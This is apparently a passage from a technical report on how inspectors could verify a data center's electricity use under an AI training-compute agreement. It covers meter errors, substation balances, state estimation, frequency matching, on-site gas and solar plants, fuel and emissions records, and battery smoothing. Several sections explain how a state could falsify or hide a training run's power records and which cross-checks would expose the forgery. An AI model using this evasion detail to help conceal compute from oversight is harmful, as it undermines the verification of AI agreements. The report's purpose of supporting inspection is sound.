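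False records are most consistent when the false values enter at the meter, because the utility calculates everything else from its readings. The bills would then match the interval data exactly. To find conflicting evidence, an inspector would need readings from separate instruments, such as the telemetry device in the same substation. Some of these instruments may share current transformers with the meter, so the inspector should check the wiring diagram before treating two readings as independent.

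A false summary is the easiest falsification to make and to expose, since the inspector only has to ask for the readings behind it. Altering the archived readings takes more work and is harder to expose. The quarter-hour readings from a 90-day run should add up to the change in the meter's running total over the same period, so someone who lowered the stored readings would also have to change the total in the meter itself, or replace the meter and explain the replacement.

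### Adding up the energy at one substation

Electricity that enters a substation either leaves it on another line or turns into heat in the equipment. An inspector can therefore test a customer's record with a simple equation:

energy in = metered energy out + losses + unexplained energy

For this calculation, the inspector adds up the readings on every incoming line, subtracts the expected losses and the readings of every customer and outgoing line, and compares the remainder with the combined error of the meters. Grid companies already do this. Australia's market operator, AEMO, makes the calculation for each local distribution area. Its *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022) describes the process and lists theft, faulty meters and wrong loss estimates among the causes of a gap.

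Suppose the 42 MW data center takes its power from a substation that also serves a town. The substation receives 100 MW, of which the town uses 57.5 MW and the transformers lose about 0.5 MW. If someone sets the data center's reading to zero, the records account for only 58 MW of the 100 MW coming in, leaving 42 MW unexplained.

The errors are much too small to explain that gap. The metering errors described earlier could throw off the incoming reading by 0.8 MW. Adding 0.6 MW for the town's meters and 0.25 MW for the losses gives a worst case of about 1.7 MW. The unexplained load is 25 times as large. Over 90 days it adds up to about 90,700 MWh, while the errors could add up to at most about 3,700 MWh.

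To make the substation balance, the state could lower the incoming reading to 58 MW. But instruments at the substation on the other end of that line recorded about 100 MW leaving. The state would have to lower that reading too, then the readings on the lines that feed that substation, and so on back to a power plant. It could stop earlier by adding the 42 MW to the town's recorded consumption, which would make every substation balance. An inspector could still look for the added load in the town's records. A training run uses as much power at night as during the day, while a town's load falls, so an extra 42 MW at four in the morning would be hard to attribute to households.

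### The same load in a national total

The balance becomes less useful as the area grows. ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports* describe the same calculation for most of Texas, where the grid operator subtracts total load and losses from total generation in every settlement interval. According to ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026), customers used 488 million MWh in 2025, an average of about 55,700 MW. The 42 MW data center would be 0.075% of that average.

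Uncertainty about grid losses alone would be enough to hide the power used by a data center of this size. Australia's networks lose about 10% of the electricity they carry, according to AEMO's *Loss factors and regional boundaries*. If a grid the size of Texas lost that much, and analysts knew the losses to within a tenth of their value, the uncertainty would be about 557 MW, or the power used by thirteen such data centers. Losses in Texas are probably lower, but even half as much would leave enough uncertainty to hide six. To hide one, a government could make the national electricity accounts balance by reporting losses of 10.08% instead of 10%.

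The next table applies the same 1% uncertainty to areas of different sizes, except for the substation, where it uses the error calculated above.

| Area | Average load | Share used by the data center | Uncertainty | Would a missing 42 MW stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 100 MW | 42% | 1.7 MW | Yes, by a factor of 25 |
| Small city or local network | 1,000 MW | 4.2% | 10 MW | Yes, by a factor of 4 |
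| Large region | 10,000 MW | 0.42% | 100 MW | No |
| Grid the size of Texas | 55,700 MW | 0.075% | 557 MW | No |

On these assumptions, the load can't be distinguished from the uncertainty once the area averages more than about 4,200 MW. An inspector might do somewhat better by looking for a change. If unexplained energy on a 5,000 MW network had been steady for a year, a rise of 42 MW that lasted exactly 90 days could be visible even though the absolute level was uncertain. But seasonal changes in losses are often larger than that, so the inspector should ask for the local figures.

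### Checking the whole network at once

Grid operators use a more powerful version of this test, called state estimation. It estimates the grid's electrical state, meaning the voltage and phase angle at every junction, from thousands of imperfect readings. It can also reveal a reading that doesn't fit the others.

The method works because operators measure more quantities than they strictly need. If they knew the electrical state exactly, they could calculate the power on every line from the laws of physics and the properties of the equipment. So they search for the electrical state whose calculated values come closest to all the readings. In symbols, they choose x to minimize:

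J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value that reading should have if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. If the readings are genuine and the network model is right, J stays close to the number of spare readings. A much larger J means something is wrong, and the readings that differ most from hᵢ(x) are the first to check.

The substation example shows how this works, if we ignore losses and assume a typical error of 1 MW. The instruments at the two ends of the incoming line each read 100 MW, those at the two ends of the town's line each read 58 MW, and the data center's single meter reads zero. The incoming power must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit puts 89.5 MW on the incoming line, 68.5 MW on the town's line and 21 MW at the data center. J is then 882, when about 3 would be normal. The data center's reading is the obvious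 one to suspect, because it is 21 MW away from the fit, twice as far as any other.

A state that controls every instrument can defeat the test by changing all the readings together. If both readings on the incoming line also drop to 58 MW, the numbers fit and J falls to zero. The state would have to alter readings all the way up to a power plant or a large enough pool of other customers, and it would need the network model to keep voltages and phase angles consistent. A national grid company has that model. State estimation therefore works well against an operator or a local utility, but much less well against a government that controls the whole grid.

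An inspector may also have trouble running the test. Liu, You and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data source authentication for wide-area synchrophasor measurements based on spatial signature extraction* that state estimation requires a complete and detailed model of the network, which may be confidential or out of date. The state under inspection would normally supply the model and could alter that too. A model of only the few substations around the data center would be easier to verify, since the inspector could visit them and compare their equipment with the model.

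### Payments, fuel and neighboring countries

The data center pays the utility, the utility pays generators or the market, and generators pay for fuel. An inspector can also compare each of these payments with the energy it was supposed to cover. For a privately owned site, the company's accounts and tax filings may be the hardest records for a utility to change. But within a group of state-owned companies, a government could easily move $5.4 million to another account.

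Fuel records are a weaker check at this scale. A coal plant burns roughly 0.4 tonnes of coal per MWh, so the run would need about 36,000 tonnes. That amount might be visible in a single plant's delivery records, but it is too small to notice in national coal figures.

Power flows across borders are more useful because two countries measure them. Each country's consumption has to satisfy this equation:

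consumption + losses = generation + net imports

Neighboring countries can confirm a state's net imports from their own meters. A state that lowers a data center's reported consumption by 42 MW must therefore also lower reported generation, raise reported losses or attribute the energy to another customer. This constraint is strongest in a small country that imports nearly all its power. If such a country uses 500 MW on average, foreign companies have metered most of its supply, and the missing 42 MW would be about 8% of the total.

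A 2018 dispute in the Balkans shows how visible a shortfall of this size can be. ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018) reported that 113 GWh had gone missing from a grid covering 25 countries since mid-January. Over about seven weeks, that averages roughly 95 MW, a little more than twice the load of the example site. The grid's average frequency fell from 50 Hz to 49.996 Hz. Clocks that keep time by counting the grid's cycles ran almost six minutes slow, which matches the drop in frequency (0.004/50 of 50 days is 5.8 minutes).

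ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, traced the deviation to the control area of Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro, specifically to Kosovo and Serbia. *How a Mysterious Case of ‘Missing Energy’ Caused Europe’s Clocks to Run* (Meyer, 2018) reported that Kosovo had been using more electricity than it produced. The Serbian grid operator EMS (2018) accused Kosovo's operator of continuously taking power it had no contract for. EMS was a party to the dispute, but it accepted the 113 GWh figure.

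The shortfall was visible because nobody generated the missing energy, so the rest of Europe's generators had to make up for it. A state that built a secret data center would presumably generate slightly more power to supply it, which would keep its border flows on schedule and the grid's frequency normal. The Balkan episode is good evidence that neighbors notice when a country takes about 95 MW it hasn't paid for, but not that they would notice a country using 42 MW of its own electricity and leaving it out of the records.

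### Matching the grid's frequency

A long record of grid frequency can also show when it was made, without relying on a time stamp from the recorder's owner. Every generator on a connected grid turns in step, so recorders hundreds of kilometers apart measure almost the same frequency at the same moment. The frequency rises and falls irregularly as people switch things on and off. Nobody can predict these movements, and they don't repeat.

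A state might replace the PMU data from a training run with data from a month when the site was idle. The power readings would be genuine, but the frequency the PMU recorded with them won't match what recorders elsewhere on the same grid measured during the run. An inspector can compare the two frequency series and see within minutes that the dates are wrong. The comparison needs a recorder outside the state's control, which a neighboring country on the same grid could provide. It doesn't work for quarter-hourly meter readings, which don't include frequency.

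Small local differences in frequency can also indicate where a recorder was. Liu and colleagues tested this with data from FNET/GridEye, a network of frequency recorders that university researchers built. They wanted to detect tampering in which someone swaps the identity numbers of two recorders, so that genuine data appear to come from the wrong place. Many grid networks are vulnerable to this because they send readings without encryption and identify each device only by its number.

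Liu and colleagues' method predicts each recorder's next frequency reading from the last few readings of all the recorders in the region. The weights in that prediction depend on how strongly load changes in one place affect frequency in another, and the method uses them as the recorder's signature. With 15 recorders and ten previous readings from each, a signature has 150 numbers. A classifier learns the signatures from past data and then checks whether new data match the signature of the recorder named as their source.

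The classifier reached 89.6% accuracy for 15 recorders in the western United States with only one second of data at a time, and 80.1% for 54 recorders in the east. Most errors involved a few pairs. The chance of confusion was 37% for two recorders 86 kilometers apart, 28% for a pair 21 kilometers apart, and only 3% for a pair 8 kilometers apart, so distance wasn't the only factor. When the researchers swapped two recorders' data for ten minutes, the swap was clear in the classifier's output.

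An inspector would have months of data instead of one second, which should make it much easier to reach a confident answer if the errors are fairly independent. But Liu and colleagues took all their data from a single day and used most of it for training. They say a trained classifier should remain valid until the grid changes substantially or someone replaces the recorders. To check a two-year-old record, an inspector would need to train the classifier on trustworthy data from about the same time.

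*Cyber Spoofing Detection for Grid Distributed Synchrophasor Using Dynamic Dual-Kernel SVM* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for detecting changes to the frequency values themselves. The classifier sorted 30-second samples into genuine data and six kinds of altered data with about 94% accuracy. It did worse when the alteration was small, and labeled about 14% of the genuine samples as altered. That false-alarm rate is far too high to support an accusation based on one sample, but a long run of alarms at one recorder would be worth investigating.

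None of these methods measures the data center's load. The FNET/GridEye recorders measure frequency, phase angle and voltage, but not current, so their data can't show how much power a customer used. A state could keep genuine frequency readings from the right place and time and change only the power readings next to them, and the frequency readings would still pass every test described above. A match shows that the recorder was running at the stated time and probably in the stated place, but the inspector still has to check the load some other way.

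Phase angles can help reveal a falsified power reading. Power flows along a line because the voltage waves at its two ends are slightly out of step, and the difference grows with the power. On a 138,000-volt line with a reactance (opposition to alternating current) of 10 ohms, roughly that of a 20-kilometer line, a flow of 42 MW creates a difference of about 1.3 degrees. If phasor measurement units (PMUs) at both ends show the angle widening by 1.3 degrees when the run began, but the power reading stays at zero, someone has probably changed the power reading. A careful forger would change the angles too, but would then have to make them consistent with the data from the next substation.

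### Governments that changed their electricity figures

The best-documented cases of falsified electricity data concern national and regional statistics. In June 2012, power industry executives said local and provincial officials had forced power plant managers to hide the full extent of China's economic slowdown from Beijing, Taipei Times (2012) reported. An executive with access to grid data said electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu provinces had fallen by more than 10% in a year, but an economist with ties to the national statistics agency said cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising consumption.

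Coal stocks supported the executives' account. Power plants were burning less coal, and 9.5 million tonnes had piled up at the port of Qinhuangdao, more than at the low point of the 2008 financial crisis. The statistics agency denied that economic data had been overstated. The report's sources were mostly anonymous, which makes it weaker evidence than an audit, but outsiders could check the coal stocks. The same check would not work for one data center, because the 36,000 tonnes of coal needed for the example run would be only 0.4% of that stockpile.

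The executive's remark about grid data matters most for an inspector. If the account is right, officials falsified the summary figures they reported to their superiors, while the grid companies' own data still showed the fall. Anyone with access to that data could have exposed the falsification.

Researchers have also used electricity figures to test other statistics. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) compared economic growth with growth in electricity use in Chinese provinces. He reasoned that officials would exaggerate economic output because their promotions depended on it, but would pay less attention to electricity figures because few people noticed them. After accounting for real reasons the two might differ, he found that reported economic growth exceeded electricity growth by more in years when a province changed its leaders. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable that Wallace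 quotes, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called output figures "man-made" in 2007 and preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans.

Wallace's test assumes that electricity figures are falsified less than output figures, which may stop being true once people rely on them. The analyst Derek Scissors said in Radio Free Asia's *China Data Fraud Spreads* that the authorities would falsify electricity figures too when someone pointed out that the figures didn't match reported growth. Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* notes that local officials have sometimes had reasons to understate the figures and sometimes to overstate them. A state hiding a data center would want to understate them. Electricity records made before anyone thought of using them to verify AI agreements should therefore be more trustworthy than later ones.

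The case of the cryptocurrency mine that a Communist Party chief protected in Fuzhou is closer to what an inspector would face, because the falsified records concerned one large computing customer. Moving the mine's electricity use into another category left the city's total unchanged, so an energy balance would not have revealed the change. The mine's meter readings would still have shown the load, unless someone altered those too. The public account, which Shen describes in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (2023), comes from Chinese state television and doesn't mention the meter.

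Changing a provincial statistic means replacing perhaps one number a month, but the example site would have produced 8,640 quarter-hourly readings and almost two million telemetry readings during the run, along with bills, maintenance logs and the readings of every line upstream. Software can quickly generate a plausible series of numbers, but it is much harder to make the series agree with a thunderstorm that tripped a nearby line, a repair visit on a particular afternoon and a neighbor's record of the same voltage dip. I know of no state that has done this for years of a single site's records, though a successful forgery would probably stay secret.

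### Forging at the time or rewriting later

A state can record false readings during the training run, or keep true records and change them once an inspection looks likely. Recording false readings from the start makes the records more consistent, because the false values flow into bills, settlement data and every backup. But the state has to decide to do this before the run starts and keep it up for the whole 90 days. The grid's engineers also need the true figures, because if they believed a 42 MW load was zero, they would misjudge how heavily their lines were loaded. Somebody would therefore probably keep a second, accurate set of readings, and an inspector might find that set or someone who had used it.

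A state that rewrites the records later can wait to see whether anyone asks, but it would then have to find all the copies. In Australia's market, copies accumulate quickly. AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports* publish the energy balance of each local area in four-week blocks, with separate preliminary, final and revised versions. The final figures for one block in spring 2025 came out about four weeks after it ended, and the second revision of an earlier block came out after about seven months. Anyone can download the files, and the operator can't recall the downloaded copies.

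If a site used 42 MW in a local area that averaged 1,000 MW, deleting the site's readings from the archive would leave the area's archived total 4.2% below the published figure. Honest revisions also change the totals, as when a utility replaces an estimate with a meter reading, so a mismatch doesn't prove forgery. The inspector would ask which meters changed and why.

A state could forge readings as it made them or rewrite them later, and which danger is greater depends on when the run took place. If the run took place before anyone expected an agreement, the state had little reason to forge readings at the time, so the main worry is later rewriting. Once an agreement takes effect, the state knows that inspectors may ask for the records, which gives it a reason to forge them from the start. If copies are kept abroad from then on, rewriting becomes impractical and forgery at the time is the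 main worry.

### A meter that belongs to the inspector

False readings at the source can be remedied with an instrument that neither the operator nor the state controls. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a power meter around a site's input cable and securing it against tampering. At transmission voltages, inspectors would instead connect their meter to current and voltage transformers, which they would have to test or replace with their own. A seal on the meter shows whether someone has opened it, though it can't prevent them from doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals this way on its monitoring equipment in nuclear plants.

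An inspector's meter could store its readings internally, sign them cryptographically and send copies abroad. The utility's archive would then matter much less.

The inspector's meter would also help with older records. If it agrees with the utility's meter for several months, the utility's multiplier and transformers are probably right, and were probably right before the inspectors arrived if nobody has replaced them. If the utility's meter instead reads half the true power, the inspector could double the old readings, as long as maintenance records or a step in the data showed when the error began. The cadence might be detectable even without that correction, because the detector scores only relative strengths, and halving every reading barely changes those. But comparing the meters can't reveal whether someone edited the archive.

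Foreign measurements have contradicted official figures before. Wallace recounts that in October 2011 the US Embassy's air monitor in Beijing read "beyond index" while the city's official estimate was "slightly polluted". The city was measuring particles of a different size, so the gap didn't prove that anyone had altered the data. An inspector's meter and a utility's meter could also disagree without any falsification if they were on opposite sides of a transformer, or if one covered only some of the site's feeds. The parties should agree in advance on exactly which power each meter measures.

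The inspectors would need a meter on every line into the site, and they would have to check for lines missing from the diagram. Even then, the meters would not record power that the site generated and used itself.

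## What on-site generation and batteries change

When utilities supplied all of a data center's power, a meter at the site's boundary recorded how much the site used. But many new AI data centers have their own power plants, and some have large batteries between the power supply and the computers. To find out how much power these sites used, an inspector needs records from sources other than the utility, many of them about fuel.

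### What a net reading leaves out

In any period, a site's electricity use is:

site use = grid imports − grid exports + on-site output + battery discharge − battery charge

The boundary meter measures only the first two terms. Its reading is net, because the site's own generation has already offset part of the load. Gross metering puts separate meters on the load and on each generator, so generation doesn't offset load in the readings.

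Suppose a 100 MW data center gets 98 MW from its own gas turbines. The utility's meter reads 2 MW, about what an inspector would expect from a site that had shut down. The meter is accurate and nobody has falsified its records, but over 90 days it records 4,320 MWh while the site uses 216,000 MWh, enough for more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s by the earlier figures. Many meters store imports and exports separately, but this doesn't reveal the missing consumption because the turbines' output never reaches the meter.

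The inspector can still set an upper limit on the site's use by adding the most its generators could have produced to the grid meter reading. If the site had 98 MW of turbines, a 2 MW reading is compatible with any load up to 100 MW. If it had no generators, the same reading rules out a large training run. The inspector therefore has to find out which generators were there at the time, including any that have since been trucked away.

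If the turbines fail and the grid takes over, the boundary reading jumps from 2 to 100 MW, and the utility's interval data can then reveal the real load. Batteries matter less for an energy total. A battery returns what it took in, minus perhaps 10 or 15% in losses, so its charging and discharging nearly cancel over a month.

### Four ways to supply a site

Nearly every large data center has backup generators, usually diesel. In the Virginia event of July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power in roughly a minute. US air pollution rules generally allow emergency engines 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit in a real emergency. Backup generators hardly affect a 90-day energy total, but they could matter for a short run. The example site with 32,000 H100s would need only 22 hours to reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Running on diesel for that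 long would burn about 240,000 liters, or eight tanker loads, and the utility's meter would record almost no power draw. The fuel supplier's delivery records and the hour counters on the engines would show that the generators had been running.

Other sites combine their own power plant with a grid connection. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Thomas, who runs the power-project tracking company Cleanview, describes many of them. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe finished ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW in January 2026. The turbines let large training runs begin before the full grid connection was ready. xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis had 1,498 MW of operating turbines by mid-2026. Because xAI combined on-site generation with grid power, the utility's records probably omit some of the electricity used to train Grok 4.

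A data center can also take power directly from a commercial power plant next door, an arrangement called co-location. Amazon has a deal to put a data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* notes. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed to switch the data center to ordinary grid service, which would put it back on a utility meter. Other projects may keep the direct connection. By November 2024, PJM had received requests to study nearly 8.5 gigawatts (8,500 megawatts) of proposed co-located load, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*.

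Some sites have no grid connection. Thomas cites Meta's Socrates project in New Albany, Ohio, where the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants. Two larger projects, Monarch in West Virginia and Joule in Utah, are also planned to be entirely off-grid. Meta's data center in El Paso will run on 813 small gas generators, with no grid supply for its first five years, so any utility records of its electricity use will begin only after that.

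| Arrangement | Example | On-site capacity | What the utility's meter records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generators | Northern Virginia data centers | At least 3,800 MW across many sites | Everything except outages and tests |
| Own plant plus grid connection | Stargate Abilene, Texas | 360 MW in January 2026 | Only the imported part |
| Power plant next door | Amazon at Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, as first planned | A nuclear plant of about 2,500 MW | Little or nothing, if the supply is direct |
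| No grid connection | Meta's Socrates, Ohio | 400 MW, due in 2026 | Nothing |

### How common on-site power is

In the United States, 4.9 GW of gas plants built for data centers were operating and 15.8 GW were under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which uses Cleanview's figures. Announced plans came to more than 115 GW. The total includes many plants at sites that have a grid connection or expect one, although the headline calls the plants off-grid. Cleanview's published totals don't separate these plants from the ones that are fully off-grid.

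In June, Thomas counted about 2 GW of on-site generating capacity operating and 1.1 GW under construction. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That would put capacity under construction at about 4.4 GW, far below November's 15.8 GW, so Cleanview has probably changed what it counts. On-site generation is still uncommon outside the United States, which had almost 90% of planned projects worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

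Many of the announced plants may never be built. Thomas found in June that 60% of the planned capacity existed only as announcements or early plans. The analytics firm Enverus expects on-site generation to supply 22.5 GW of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36% of the capacity added (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). Even if only that much is built, utility records would be incomplete or missing for about a third of new capacity.

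The gap probably affects training more than inference. Thomas points out that a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power failure, while an inference service that fails leaves its customers without a product. Developers can therefore accept less reliable power for training. Utilities may have the least information about training sites, which inspectors most want to check.

### What new US rules would record

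PJM's old rules for calculating transmission charges let a customer subtract the output of its own generators from its load. A rural cooperative warned that a data center could end up "netting out to zero" and avoid most of the costs of a grid it still relied on. In December 2025, FERC found that these rules were no longer reasonable and ordered PJM to rewrite them, with a transition period and exemptions for some existing contracts.

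According to FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), PJM had designed its rules for subtracting load with small loads in mind, such as a warehouse with solar panels, and had set no limit on how much a customer could subtract. PJM left the subtracted load out of its planning but still had to supply it whenever the customer's generator failed.

Under the December order, whoever arranges transmission for a co-located data center must choose one of four services. Two are ordinary network service and a temporary version of it for customers waiting for grid upgrades. The other two, firm and non-firm contract demand, are for sites that agree to limit how much power they take from the grid. In June 2026 FERC approved penalties for each hour in which a site exceeds its limit during at least one five-minute interval. Someone will therefore have to keep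 five-minute readings at the grid connection, whereas PJM accepts hourly totals for most load.

Those readings will still be net, because the limit applies only to power taken from the grid. But the order may also lead to some gross metering. FERC holds that a co-located data center benefits from second-by-second balancing, and from the grid's ability to restart after a blackout, even if its net use is zero. If PJM charges for these services by the data center's total load, someone will have to measure that load. None of this applies to off-grid sites or to areas outside PJM.

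The federal government has also encouraged companies to supply their own power. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2026). In July, President Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. The pledge is nonbinding, according to Inside Climate News.

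Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power supplies for their data centers. This doesn't necessarily lead to on-site generation, because a company that buys from a new plant across the state still receives the power through a utility's meter. Companies also agree to pay for the power and infrastructure built for them "whether they use the electricity or not", which could make old bills less useful as evidence. If seven-year-old ledgers show only what such a customer paid, an inspector can't divide the payment by the price to find how much electricity it used.

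### From gas to megawatts

A gas plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it needs to generate one kilowatt-hour, which Americans measure in British thermal units (Btu). One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 9,000 turns about 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity. At that heat rate, supplying 100 MW for a day takes:

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu per kWh = 21,600 million Btu

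That is about 21 million cubic feet of gas. An inspector who knows how much gas the plant burned can reverse the calculation to find its average power:

average power = daily fuel ÷ (24 × heat rate)

The answer depends heavily on the heat rate, as the same 21,600 million Btu shows:

| Assumed equipment | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells or an efficient combined-cycle plant | 7,000 | 129 MW |
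| Gas engines or modern aircraft-type turbines | 9,000 | 100 MW |
| Small or older turbines | 11,000 | 82 MW |

An inspector who doesn't know the equipment can say only that the plant averaged between about 82 and 129 MW. Knowing the turbine model might reduce the uncertainty in the heat rate to about 5% either way, which gives 95 to 105 MW. A 5 MW error is about six times the worst-case error of a revenue meter at this load, and is about as much power as 3,800 H100s use in training.

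Two details could easily cause a larger error. Manufacturers often quote heat rates using the fuel's lower heating value, which leaves out the heat in the exhaust's water vapor, while American gas companies bill by the higher heating value, which is about 11% greater for natural gas. Turbines also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at part load, perhaps 20% more at half power. Off-grid sites often keep spare units running in case one fails, so their turbines may normally run at part load. The inspector should ask how many units were running and at what output.

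The 90 GWh run in the earlier example would take about 810,000 million Btu of fuel at a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kWh. With a 5% error, the inspector would know the energy to within 4.5 GWh, enough to detect a run of that size and to refute a claim that the site was switched off. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 0.9 GWh, a fifth of the error. Fuel records can't confirm compliance with a limit that low unless the site should have been burning almost no fuel.

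### Records that can replace the utility's

The closest substitute for the utility's meter is often the meter of another company that sells the data center electricity. Thomas describes several sites where a separate company owns the power plant. Williams will supply Meta under a ten-year agreement at its site in Bowling Green, Ohio, and VoltaGrid is installing engines for Oracle in Texas. A seller normally measures the electricity it sells, and it isn't the company under inspection. But the seller may charge mainly for capacity, so the inspector should check how precisely the contract requires it to meter energy. If the data center's operator owns the plant, there is no sale and possibly no independent meter.

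Gas pipelines provide the next best record. US interstate pipelines post how much gas is scheduled for each delivery point each day, and federal rules require them to keep these postings for three years. The postings show what customers arranged to take, which can differ from what they burned. The meter at the delivery point measures actual deliveries, usually hourly, but the pipeline company doesn't publish those readings. A plant connected to an intrastate pipeline, as in much of Texas, or to a local gas company may not appear in the postings. The supplier's monthly invoices would still show the plant's total gas use, and supplier and customer normally keep them for several years for tax purposes.

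Emissions monitoring could be even more useful, where it applies. Under Part 75 of EPA's air rules, plants report hourly fuel energy, emissions and electrical output for each generating unit. Gas plants can often use fuel flow meters instead of sensors in the stack. Plants keep the underlying records for at least three years, and EPA keeps the published hourly data online for much longer. At an off-grid site without a large battery, hourly output would follow the computing load closely enough to show the start, plateau and end of a run. When a monitor fails, the data contain substitute values for those hours, which the rules tend to make too high.

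The programs that use Part 75 generally apply to generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, whether or not they are connected to the grid. An off-grid plant that Williams owns might therefore have to report, while one that a data center company runs only for itself probably wouldn't. The 25 MW threshold applies to each generator separately. Monarch's first phase will have 2,000 MW of capacity, but its Caterpillar engines produce about 2 MW each, so the whole plant could fall outside the rules.

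The main federal surveys of power plants are weaker evidence still. EIA's Form 860 collects equipment data once a year from owners of plants of 1 MW or more, and Form 923 collects fuel use and generation, monthly for some plants and annually for the rest. EIA publishes both plant by plant. But the forms' instructions have limited them to plants connected to the grid, so a fully off-grid site wouldn't appear. EIA revises the forms every few years, so an inspector should check which version applied at the time. EIA's proposed data center survey might fill the gap, since its pilots included questions about on-site generation, but its data would be annual and confidential.

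Air permits do cover off-grid plants, because they depend on what a plant emits. Thomas found that permits often list turbine models and capacities that companies leave out of press releases. An inspector can get a heat rate from the model and an upper limit on output from the capacity, though the permit doesn't measure actual output. Major sources of pollution must also keep monitoring records for five years, and these often include monthly fuel use or operating hours. A missing permit is weak evidence that a site has no turbines, since Newsroom America reports that xAI ran some of its Memphis turbines without one. Satellite images help when permits are missing. Thomas used them to count engines and found a large plant in West Jordan, Utah, that had started operating with almost no press attention.

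| Record | Finest interval | How long the holder keeps it | Does it cover an off-grid plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seller's meter | Set by contract | Set by contract | Yes, if a separate company sells the power |
| Interstate pipeline postings | Day, scheduled gas only | 3 years | Yes, if the plant has its own delivery point |
| Gas supplier's meter | Usually an hour | Set by contract | Yes |
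| Fuel invoices | Month | Usually several years | Yes |
| Air permit and its records | Often a month | 5 years at major sources | Yes |
| Part 75 emissions data | Hour | 3 years at the plant, longer at EPA | Only some generators above 25 MW |
| EIA Form 860 | Year, capacity only | Published indefinitely | No |
| EIA Form 923 | Month or year | Published indefinitely | No |
| EU emissions trading reports | Year | 10 years | Yes, above 20 MW of fuel input |

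The European Union's emissions trading system has the simplest coverage rule. It applies to sites that can burn fuel at a rate above 20 MW, whether or not they have a grid connection, so it includes some data centers whose only generators are for backup. But its carbon totals are annual, so they can't show when a run took place.

None of these records is frequent enough to show the one-second cycle of training. A government that controls the gas company and the environment agency could also tamper with them, as it could with electricity records. But an inspector can check the pipeline, stack and invoice records against each other. Burning 21,600 million Btu of natural gas releases about 1,150 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the amounts of gas delivered and billed should match the emissions.

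### Nuclear, solar and imported fuel

A nuclear reactor refuels only every 18 to 24 months, so its fuel purchases can't show what it produced in a particular month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes each reactor's power level every day, but a reactor usually runs at full power whether its electricity goes to a data center or to the grid. The inspector has to calculate the data center's use by subtracting the plant's own consumption and its deliveries to the grid from its total output.

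Small metering errors then become important. If a plant generates 2,500 MW and delivers 2,000 MW to the grid, an error of 0.8% in each reading could throw off the difference by 36 MW, nearly the whole load of the 42 MW site in the earlier example. A meter on the line between the power plant and the data center would be far more accurate, and the plant's owner probably has one for billing.

Solar panels use no fuel, so no supplier has delivery records. An inspector can instead calculate how much power the panels could have produced from their area and archived satellite measurements of sunlight. This gives only an upper limit on the solar power used, because some may have gone unused on sunny days. Running the 42 MW site on solar power alone would take roughly 170 MW of panels, covering about four square kilometers, and enough batteries for the night. An installation that size would be visible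 in satellite images.

Imported fuel leaves a record in another country, because the exporter and the shipping company know how much liquefied natural gas a ship carried. But one large cargo could fuel a 100 MW plant for about 160 days, and most importing countries have many other uses for the gas, so national import totals can't identify one data center. Deliveries to the site are more informative. An off-grid plant without a pipeline would need about 25 truckloads of liquefied gas a day to produce 100 MW, and that much traffic would leave records at the terminal and appear in satellite images.

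### Smoothing the one-second cycle

Batteries create a different problem for an inspector, because they can smooth out the regular power swings of training before they reach the meter at the site boundary, even when the utility supplies all the power. Companies have good reasons to install them. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warn in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that large training jobs can cause repeated swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. In a trace from a real training job, they found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to frequencies at which turbine shafts and long transmission lines naturally oscillate.

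Off-grid sites need batteries even more because they have no large grid to absorb the swings in demand. Thomas explains that AI loads can change faster than any engine or turbine can follow. Meta's Bowling Green site will have batteries that can deliver 339 MW and store 678 MWh. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't produce site-wide fluctuations like those from training, so smoothing removes the pattern that distinguishes training from inference.

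Flattening the cycle takes little storage. The example site uses 46 MW for two-thirds of each second and 34 MW for the other third. To hold the boundary reading at 42 MW, a battery or capacitor has to supply 4 MW during the longer phase and absorb 8 MW during the shorter one. That is about 0.74 kilowatt-hours per cycle, roughly what an electric bicycle's battery holds, or 83 joules for each of the 32,000 chips. The expensive part is the electronics, which must switch between supplying 4 MW and absorbing 8 MW every second for months.

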